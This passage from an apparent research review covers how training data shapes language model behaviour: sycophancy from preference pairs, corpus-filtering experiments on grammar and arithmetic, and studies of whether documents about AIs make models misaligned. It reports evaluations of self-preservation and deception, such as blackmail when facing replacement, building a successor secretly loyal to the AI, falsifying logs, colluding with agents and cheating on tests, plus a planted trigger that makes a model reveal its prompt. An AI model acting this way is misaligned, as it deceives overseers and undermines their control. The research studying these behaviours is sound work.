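where a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. Scores near 1 indicate tight, separate groups, and scores near 0 indicate groups that overlap. The average was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random.

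Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but neither explained most of the variation. The average distance was 1.18 between models that shared a pretrained model and 1.33 between models that didn't, so sharing one made them only about 11 percent closer. Random seeds also contributed to the variation. Even after averaging over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions.

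The result is unlikely to be due to fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and might preserve more of the pretrained model than full fine-tuning does. The researchers found the same grouping in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. However, OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training objective as well as in pretraining data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A better test of the corpus would be to give the same instruction data to models that differ only in their pretraining data, such as the 25 in the stereotype study.

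### A behaviour that came from preference pairs

Some behaviours come mainly from one step of post-training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The test used 11 objections and 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO, and RL changed this rate little.

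The researchers then repeated the DPO step with different data. In about half of the original pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the better response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35 percent. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. The prompts and responses were the same in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

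The pairs contain no clear examples of the behaviour. Only 4 percent have more than one turn, and in the 11 where a user corrects a fact, both responses comply with the request. But Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variance in the student's rate. The student learned a difference between its teachers that was not visible in any single response, so searching the data for sycophantic conversations would have missed the cause.

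DPO does not always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs came from a larger mix of models, sycophancy fell slightly at that step. When Blank and colleagues repeated the step with responses from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The experiments all began after SFT, so they do not show how much of the tendency to give in came from pretraining.

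## Retraining a model with one kind of text removed or added

Researchers can test whether a model needs a certain kind of text by training one model on a corpus that contains it and another on the same corpus without it. This is the most direct test of cause, because it measures the text's effect instead of inferring it from wording, frequencies or gradients. The comparison also tests generalisation, since a second model that can still handle new cases of the removed kind must have learned how from other text.

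Filtered corpus training removes one kind of text from the pretraining data and retrains the model. Researchers have used it to study grammar, arithmetic and text about AI. Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without a single document, and Hubble adds passages to the training data.

### From a filter to an accuracy difference

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the text precisely enough for a program to recognise it.
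2. Filter the corpus, and check by hand what the filter removed and what it missed.
3. Replace the lost volume with other text, so that all models train on the same number of tokens.
4. Train models on the full and filtered corpora with the same design and settings, using several random seeds. As a control, train another group after removing the same amount of text at random.
5. Test all the models on new examples of the removed kind.

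The main result is the accuracy difference

Δ = A_full − A_filtered,

where A is the average accuracy over the seeds.

Suppose models must choose the grammatical sentence from each of many pairs, so that guessing gives 50 percent. They score 90 percent after training on the full corpus, 86 percent on the filtered corpus and 89 percent after random removal. Δ is 4 points, but removing the same amount of text at random lowers the score by 1 point, so the loss specific to the removed construction is 3 points. The random-removal models score 39 points above guessing and the filtered models 36, so about 92 percent of the ability remains without direct examples.

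Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether a 3-point difference could be chance. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points (√2), so a 3-point difference is only about two standard errors from zero. With five runs in each group, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

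### Grammar from indirect evidence

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction between direct and indirect evidence from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence for a construction is text that contains it, while indirect evidence is text from which a learner has to infer that the construction is grammatical.

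Patil, Jumelet and colleagues introduced filtered corpus training in 2024 to see how much grammar models learn from indirect evidence alone. They trained small models, including transformers with about 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they wrote a filter, removed the matching sentences and retrained. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ only slightly and in which only one sentence is grammatical. In one pair, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and the version with "herself" is wrong. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Removing all the direct evidence generally had modest effects.

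Other sentences must therefore have taught the models these rules. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences. They trained five models on the same corpus and used influence functions to rank its sentences by how much each supported the right choice on one set of BLiMP pairs. After discarding the direct evidence, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences for each phenomenon, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, then retrained and tested the new models on other pairs. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

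Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did, for every phenomenon and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. If the choice of sentences made no difference, the chance of all five models losing more accuracy than their controls would be 1/32, the smallest p-value that five pairs of runs can give.

Many of the influential sentences share part of the phenomenon's structure. Like the sentence about Victoria, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a subject and a matching reflexive pronoun, but it has no relative clause between them. The effects were also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered the score by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's.

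In tests by Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC, the approximation behind this ranking, only weakly predicted the results of retraining. It may be better at finding a large group of useful sentences than at predicting the effect of an arbitrary subset.

On the five phenomena common enough to compare, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence reduced performance less than removing the indirect evidence. But the direct sentences were chosen at random, whereas the indirect ones were the most influential of over two million. Removing the most influential direct sentences would be a fairer comparison.

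The largest losses are also hard to interpret, because they generally came from phenomena the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the models trained on the full corpus scored 31 percent, which is worse than guessing, so a lower score after retraining does not show that an ability was lost. BLiMP's pairs come from templates with a small vocabulary, and removing some of the sentences may have affected the model's preferences about those templates more than its grammar.

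### A rare phrase and its common relatives

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, started from a theory of which sentences matter, which influence functions do not need. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural noun. Their filter found 2,448 of these in BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words meant to be similar in size to what a child hears. That is about 0.02 percent of its sentences.

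They trained 12-layer transformers with three seeds per condition and tested them on phrases absent from the corpus. To pass an item, the model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 1/2⁴, or 6.25 percent, of the time. The score for a phrase C was

(1/|C|) log [P_model(C | preceding words) / P_unigram(C)],

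where |C| is its length and P_unigram(C) is the product of its words' frequencies. Dividing by this product stops a model from preferring a phrase merely because its words are common.

Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 percent. Models trained with every detected example removed still scored 47 percent, so they kept about 64 percent of the advantage over guessing. Models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored zero, so short word sequences are unlikely to explain the result.

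Misra and Mahowald then removed related constructions as well, each time topping up the corpus with other text.

| Also removed | Sentences affected | Effect on the unseen phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "The" phrases, such as "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases such as "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| All plural measures treated as singular, such as "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
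| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | 571,874 | Smaller than the large effects above |

Removing text at random did less harm than removing singular measures, even though it took out about nine times as much text. So the models seem to have learned partly from phrases like "a few days" that a plural quantity can behave as a single thing. Removing these related phrases mattered much less when the corpus still contained the rare phrases.

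Misra and Mahowald also divided the 2,448 examples into two equal halves, one with many different words in the phrase's slots and one with fewer. Models generally learned the construction better from the more varied half.

### When related evidence points the wrong way

Learning from related constructions can also lead to mistakes. English speakers say both "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water", but they say only "the baby laughed", not "Mom laughed the baby". Children sometimes make this mistake and later stop, although adults rarely correct them systematically.

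Linguists have proposed two explanations for how children learn not to say "Mom laughed the baby". According to preemption, children repeatedly hear "Mom made the baby laugh" where "Mom laughed the baby" would have meant the same thing, and conclude that people don't say the latter. According to entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "the baby laughed", is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby". The two are hard to tell apart with human data, because any sentence that counts as evidence under preemption also counts under entrenchment.

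In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) separated the two by filtering the training data. They trained models with 115 million parameters on about 26 million words of transcribed conversations between children and carers, with five seeds per condition. For each of six verbs, such as "laugh", "cry" and "sleep", they prepared two corpora. They removed every sentence of the "made me laugh" type from one (99 sentences for "laugh") and the same number of other uses of the verb from the other, so the verb was equally frequent in both. They then measured the models' loss on new sentences such as "Tommy laugh Mary", with every verb in its base form to match the training text.

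Preemption predicts that models trained without phrases like "made me laugh" should assign a higher probability to sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary". For most of the verbs, the probability fell instead. When Wang and colleagues removed this construction for all verbs at once (7,452 sentences), the results were closer to what preemption predicts, although the effects were weak.

Their explanation is that verbs such as "boil" occur in both constructions, which teaches the model that the two go together. A sentence like "she made me laugh" then makes "she laughed me" more likely instead of ruling it out. They also found that the losses on the two kinds of test sentence usually moved in the same direction after a training batch containing "made me laugh". This evidence is weaker than the filtering result, because both test sentences contain the same names and verb, so training on the verb alone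 could make both more likely. However, for the rarest case, "smile", the filtering result comes from removing only 15 sentences.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports causal evidence for preemption, but Wang and colleagues object that the study measured the gap between the losses on the two constructions. Suppose the loss is 5.0 on "Tommy laugh Mary" and 3.0 on "Tommy make Mary laugh". Removing sentences of the second kind from the training data might raise its loss to 3.8 and leave the first at 5.0. The gap would shrink from 2.0 to 1.2 only because the model had become less familiar with the correct form, but this could be misread as greater tolerance of the mistake.

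### Can a model work out zero?

The grammar experiments remove examples of a rule but leave its parts in the corpus. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tried to remove the concept of zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums of single digits, such as 4+9−8+8=13, in which the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 or 20. They then tested the models on sums that included the number zero, such as 2+6+0=8 or 3−3=0.

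Some researchers think that language helps children form number concepts, so Zeng and colleagues compared models with and without earlier training on text. They filtered OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, by turning most numerals into words and dropping documents that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". This left 45.1 percent of the documents. The main models had 124 million parameters, the same number as the smallest GPT-2.

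None of the models, pretrained or not, learned to handle zero, although they learned to solve the other sums. But when 64 of the 10,000 sums contained zero, the model pretrained on filtered text scored above 60 percent, and with 1,024 it scored above 90 percent. Pretraining reduced the number of sums containing zero needed for the same accuracy by 48.5 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval 41 to 56 percent).

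Larger models have already been trained on text about zero, so Zeng and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B new symbols for all the digits and signs, with random starting embeddings, and trained them on the same sums. The models did no better on sums containing the new symbol for zero. This is a somewhat different test, because these models could have learned what zero is from pretraining but failed to connect that knowledge with a new symbol that had appeared in training only at the end of answers like 10.

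The failure may have little to do with zero as a concept. When the researchers held out each of the other digits in the same way, the middle digits were the easiest and 0 and 9 were the hardest. In base 8, where 7 is the highest digit, 0 and 7 were the hardest. They suggest that a model can place an unknown digit between its neighbours, which is easier for a 4 than for a digit at either end. The difficulty of 9 favours this explanation over one specific to zero, because 9 isn't conceptually unusual. The models were small and had to answer immediately, so the result doesn't show what a large model could do if it could reason in writing about the new symbol.

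### Ten experiments in one training run

The main obstacle to this kind of test is the compute it requires. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to validate their method, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though each model had only 67 million parameters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose combining many experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and changed 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8 percent, for ten experiments. The table lists six of the experiments.

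| Material | Tokens changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texts for a test of verbatim completion | 1.1B | The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word without having trained on exact copies |
| Random and unusual strings | 246M | Strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise |
| Text with a hidden trigger | 235M | The trigger made the model reveal more of its prompt |
| School mathematics problems | 180M | Accuracy rose, including slightly on problems with more steps than those in training |
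| Benchmark questions with answers | 106M | Scores rose by about 1 point after 4 copies and 19 points after 144 |
| Texts about invented facts | 26M | The model answered 25% of questions about the facts |

In the last experiment, a program checked the model every 1,000 steps and adjusted how many paraphrases of the facts to insert next. The mathematics experiment is the most relevant to generalisation because the model solved some problems longer than any it had been trained on.

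The original OLMo 2 1B served as the comparison. The new model started with the same parameters and was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the changes. Both training runs ended with the same reduction in learning rate. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the original scored 55.51 percent and the new model 55.15 percent, so the changes had little overall effect.

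The experiments could still have affected one another. They are independent if each experiment's result has the same distribution whether it is run alone or with any set of the others. Testing every combination would require the many training runs that combining the experiments was meant to avoid, so Bordt and Pawelczyk used short runs from an intermediate checkpoint. In each run, they replaced about 1 percent of the data with material from one experiment and measured the results of all the experiments.

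They first tried this on benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects of their own experiments on one another, though the method wasn't suitable for the verbatim completion experiment. Effects tended to be smaller when they inserted all the material together than when they inserted each kind alone. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning everything in a short run, but that is also a kind of interference. It is more reassuring that the full run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies.

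The run took 15 days on eight GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Ten separate runs of this size would have taken 28,800 GPU-hours, so sharing one run saved about 90% of the computation. However, a single shared run cannot show how much the results would vary with another seed.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments in one training run when each changes little of the data and has a narrowly defined outcome. Removing several grammatical constructions at once would be riskier. Dai and colleagues found that removing the indirect evidence for one grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points on phenomena of the same broad type, compared with 0.4 points on others. The effects of two experiments on agreement in the same run could therefore easily be confused.

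### Leaks, lost evidence and small models

If a filter misses some examples, a model can seem to generalise when it has learned from the ones that remained. In a final hand check, Misra and Mahowald found that their filter caught 17 of 18 rare phrases. At that rate, it would have missed about 144 in the whole corpus. To test whether missed examples mattered, they replaced 300 of the phrases with versions in a scrambled word order and checked whether the models learned that order. The scrambled phrases made almost no difference, so 300 stray examples probably teach a model little. But because the hand check covered only 18 phrases, the filter's true detection rate could be as low as 73 percent, which would leave about 900 examples in the corpus.

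Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of their indirect evidence by hand. How they define the removed text also matters. Their filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns covers only the nouns used in BLiMP, so "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence, although most people would call it a plain example of the rule. For this phenomenon, the experiment tests whether a model can extend a rule to other nouns, not whether it can learn the rule without examples.

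Indirect mentions are harder to remove than examples. A web page might explain a grammatical rule without using it, and Zeng and colleagues' filter would turn "0%" into "zero percent". The filter also left common dates and times in place. These leaks do not undermine their main result, because the models failed on zero despite them. Leaks are a much bigger problem for a claim that an ability survives filtering than for a claim that it disappears.

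Filters can also remove too much. Patil and colleagues preferred broad filters, which miss fewer examples of the construction but also discard sentences that don't contain it. If a filter for "a beautiful five days" had also deleted "a few days", the models would have done worse, and the researchers might have wrongly concluded that models need direct examples of the construction. Removing text at random would not reveal this error, because it leaves most of the related sentences in place. Removing each related construction separately, as Misra and Mahowald did, shows which ones matter.

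It is uncertain how far results from small models apply to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways, but also that the documents influencing larger models share fewer words with the test. If a model with 67 million parameters can learn a rule from indirect evidence, a larger one probably can too, but a small model's failure may only reflect its size.

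Continuing training from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than training from scratch, which makes experiments on larger models practical. Bordt and Pawelczyk's study comes with software for doing this with OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, called *Pretrain Experiments*. This method works better for adding new text than for removing a common construction, because the model will probably have learned the construction before the checkpoint.

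## Testing whether models act as their training data says AIs act

Science fiction, news stories and AI safety research describe many AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. Developers train language models on this text and then train them to answer as AI assistants. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training on such descriptions makes a model more likely to behave that way. An AI system is misaligned if it acts on aims that conflict with those of its developers or users.

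A model that acts as its training documents say AIs act would be generalising in an unusual way, because it would have to turn a description into behaviour, often in situations that the documents don't mention. Models can do this in simple cases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example demonstrated this.

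### Four models and two sets of questions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by removing text about AI from a corpus and by adding more. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. The midtraining data included multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. The four main models differ in what they learned about AI:

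- The unfiltered model trained on the corpus as it was.
- The filtered model trained on the corpus without most of its text about AI. A list of terms flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 percent of the midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced these with repeats of other documents.
- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action. These made up about 1 percent of the tokens in both stages.
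- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus the same share of documents about AIs that choose the aligned action.

The synthetic documents include research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots. Each describes a situation an AI faced, what the AI did, and why it rejected the alternative.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor share its developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned option, averaged over four prompt formats and both orders of the options.

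The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and generated nearly 3,000 documents of each kind for each question. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and generated no documents for them. If a model only reproduced what the documents say about particular situations, its answers should change only on the questions that have documents.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end.

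| Change to the data | Matched, base | Unmatched, base | Matched, post-trained | Unmatched, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misalignment documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
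| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Alignment documents in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Alignment documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

### Reproduction, transfer and guessing

The alignment documents had almost the same effect on both sets of questions. They lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on the matched set and from 40 to 6 percent on the unmatched set. Recalling documents about the same situation can't explain the second result, so the models had learned something that they applied to situations the documents didn't cover.

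Misalignment documents spread throughout training had a much weaker effect. They raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the matched questions and left it at 40 percent on the others. This could be reproduction without transfer, but it could also mean that the model's answers became less certain, without a stronger tendency to choose misaligned actions. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. Always choosing the first option would score exactly 50 percent, because each question appears in both orders, and the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one position.

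The models that received misalignment documents late in training are better evidence for the hypothesis. They chose the misaligned option in 60 to 74 percent of cases, well above chance, and the increase was nearly as large on the unmatched questions as on the matched ones. Late documents also had a larger effect than documents spread throughout training, though there were only about a tenth as many. Hubble found a similar pattern for passages, whose memorisation faded if the copies came early in training.

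How far the learning carried over is less certain. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping subjects, such as deception and power-seeking. The misaligned option is also easy to recognise, since GPT-5.2 picked it 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model could therefore do well on the unmatched questions by learning that AIs choose the considerate option, without becoming any more honest in other tasks.

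Two further results suggest that the transfer was narrow. The alignment documents made little difference to five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness. When Tice and colleagues midtrained models on fiction with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the rate of misaligned choices fell much less than with the alignment documents. The researchers suggest that those documents may have worked better because they resembled the test. But many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

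Filtering lowered the rate from 45 to 31 percent on the matched questions and from 40 to 22 percent on the unmatched ones. This is the only comparison that tests the effect of text people wrote about AI. However, the filter removed far more than stories about dangerous machines. It dropped any document that mentioned OpenAI or language models, and any that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous", which could include a review of a robot vacuum cleaner. The result suggests that ordinary text about AI makes misaligned choices more likely, but not that depictions of misaligned AIs are responsible. To test whether they are, one run could remove only those depictions and another could remove the same amount of neutral text about AI.

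### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, using Olmo 3's example responses and response pairs but no reinforcement learning. The model trained on alignment documents throughout still made misaligned choices on only 13 percent of the matched questions, compared with 35 percent for the unfiltered model. Its rate had risen slightly, from 9 percent before post-training. The researchers attribute this to safety examples in the post-training data that mostly concern toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking by the AI.

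One result conflicts with the hypothesis. After post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model (27 versus 35 percent on the matched questions, and 19 versus 29 percent on the others). The researchers suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. But the models that received these documents late still made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, so this explanation would have to depend on when a model sees them. The result could also be due to chance, because each model was trained with only one random seed and the reported errors cover differences between prompts, not between runs.

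Ordinary training can also produce low misalignment rates without any of these documents. Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, which trained on far more text and had similar post-training, made misaligned choices on 15 percent of the matched questions and 11 percent of the unmatched ones, close to the rates of the post-trained alignment model. Adding alignment documents to a stronger model might therefore help less on this test, because there is less room for improvement.

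The alignment documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment. It appeared in all four main models after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice.

### A larger model with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, first on example responses and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. The reasoning training included no safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

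On the two-option questions, the model trained on alignment documents scored best and the one trained on misalignment documents scored worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the earlier study, especially on the unmatched questions, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often. The effect of the misalignment documents also tended to disappear with reasoning training.

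The researchers next ran seven tests in a chat format. In one, the model faces replacement and can blackmail someone. Another uses real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to produce deceptive replies. On five of the seven tests, models trained on alignment documents scored about the same as models trained on misalignment documents. On the other two, the models trained on alignment documents did better on blackmail but worse on a test of concern for human well-being.

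The models trained on either kind of document did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without extra documents. Self-fulfilling misalignment predicts that the two kinds should push a model in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made alignment more salient to the model, whichever choice the AI in the document made. The same explanation could apply to the surprising result from Tice and colleagues, where models made fewer misaligned choices after post-training if either kind of document had been spread throughout training than if they had seen neither.

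In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them opportunities to break rules secretly, and others set programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The alignment model did best on tests of whether models would falsify logs or collude with other agents, but worst on a test of verifying long documents. The three models' averages across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

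### Which differences could explain the conflict

The two studies found effects in the same direction on the questions they shared. Their results conflict mostly on tests that less closely resemble the documents, and the studies also differ in other ways.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout, in midtraining, or at the end | Between pretraining and post-training |
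| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 500 million late | About 340 million tokens |
| Other text in that stage | Yes | None |
| Post-training | Example responses and response pairs, with some safety data | Example responses and reinforcement learning, without safety data |
| Main measure | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat and agent tests |
| Written reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |

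The amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI used about two-thirds as much text as the smaller models received in the late conditions, where the effects were largest. A bigger model with more pretraining might need more documents to change its behaviour, but OpenAI has not disclosed its model's size or pretraining data.

Late insertion can't explain the conflict by itself either. The condition with documents at the end is the closest match to OpenAI's procedure, and the effects of both kinds of document survived post-training in that condition. But those models weren't trained with reinforcement learning, so earlier insertion might still produce effects that survive reinforcement learning, as OpenAI suggests.

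Post-training is a better candidate, because reinforcement learning may change how a model decides what to do even when the practice problems have nothing to do with AI safety. In the OpenAI experiment, scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during this stage. A fair test would apply reinforcement learning to the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are public, and repeat the two-option questions as training proceeds.

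How behaviour is measured probably matters at least as much. A two-option question describes the dilemma and spells out both actions, much as the documents do. An agent that is failing a programming task has to notice for itself that cheating is possible, and its prompt may not resemble a document about AI at all. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for tests of this kind, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's finding that the effect doesn't appear in such tests.

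### Documents against a few examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can override what a model learns from documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Some of the midtraining documents describe clerks who follow a charter and share out the work among qualified crews regardless of price. Others describe clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, the models are unlikely to have learned about it before midtraining.

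The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters. After midtraining on 190 million tokens of these documents, it learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest. The researchers then tested it on cases where the two differed. The version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the version trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Both versions were trained on the same examples, so the documents must have determined how each one generalised from them.

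This effect was fragile. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. When 2 percent favoured the charter instead, the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. Those 164 were the only examples that revealed which motive to follow, and they all favoured the same one, so the result is less surprising than it looks. But a mixture with equal numbers of examples for each motive also weakened the effect of the documents.

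In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. It could repeat what it had learned from the documents but no longer acted on it. Asking a model about its values could therefore give a false picture of its behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples never demonstrate, by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Midtraining on the charter raised GLM's compliance with these two rules from 19 to 53 percent, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI applying them. Some of the apparent generalisation from principles may therefore come from demonstrations in the midtraining text.

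In a separate experiment, the models learned an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on examples that used only some of the language's rules made the models less likely to follow the other rules.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the charter documents too. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on example responses, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These results support the idea that post-training partly explains OpenAI's findings, although most conditions had one seed and the setting is much simpler than real work.

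Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as showing that documents about the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models improved behaviour on new agent tests, and that the gains could survive reinforcement learning. These documents may prepare a model for its later role better than reports about fictional AIs do, because they explain how one particular assistant should behave.

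Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove such effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many training tokens as the answers.

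### An assistant's voice from the start of pretraining

Documents might have a more lasting effect if they came earlier in training and presented the AI's own words. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments averaging 53 tokens to about 10 percent of the documents in a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3. Another model wrote the comments in the first person, as an assistant judging the text by a written constitution. Each comment followed a special token that also marked the assistant's replies in post-training.

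The researchers trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One version received the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. All versions then had the same post-training on example conversations, without reinforcement learning. The main test of transfer was a set of moral dilemmas that the training did not target, each involving an AI system. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them.

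Comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices on the dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with no comments, and by about 19 points compared with comments only in midtraining. The late comments gave no benefit on this test, although they were at least as good as early ones at making the model resist attempts to obtain harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the reductions in risky choices were only about 2 and 4 points. The advantage of starting early may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

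This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents change a base model most. The difference may be partly due to the tests. Recent text could be enough to change answers to questions that closely resemble it, while values that apply to unfamiliar dilemmas might need more varied exposure. The form of the text also differs. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, third-person comments did hardly better than no comments on a test of following the constitution. Text that describes an assistant may therefore teach a model less about how to behave than text in the assistant's own voice.

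The early comments helped with the dilemmas only when the post-training conversations expressed the same character. The advantage shrank when the researchers instead used ordinary answers to the same prompts. They call the connection between the two stages "persona binding".

To trace what came from pretraining, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did, so the citations must have come from pretraining. They are partly reproduction, since the comments had cited the same articles, but the model also generalised from notes on web pages to conversations with users.

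### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation of such results, which they call the persona selection model. To predict text well, a model in pretraining has to learn how people, fictional characters and AI systems of many kinds speak and act. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code can make the Assistant worse in general. Writing insecure code because the user asked for it isn't a sign of bad character, and researchers found that adding such requests to the training prompts prevented the wider misalignment.

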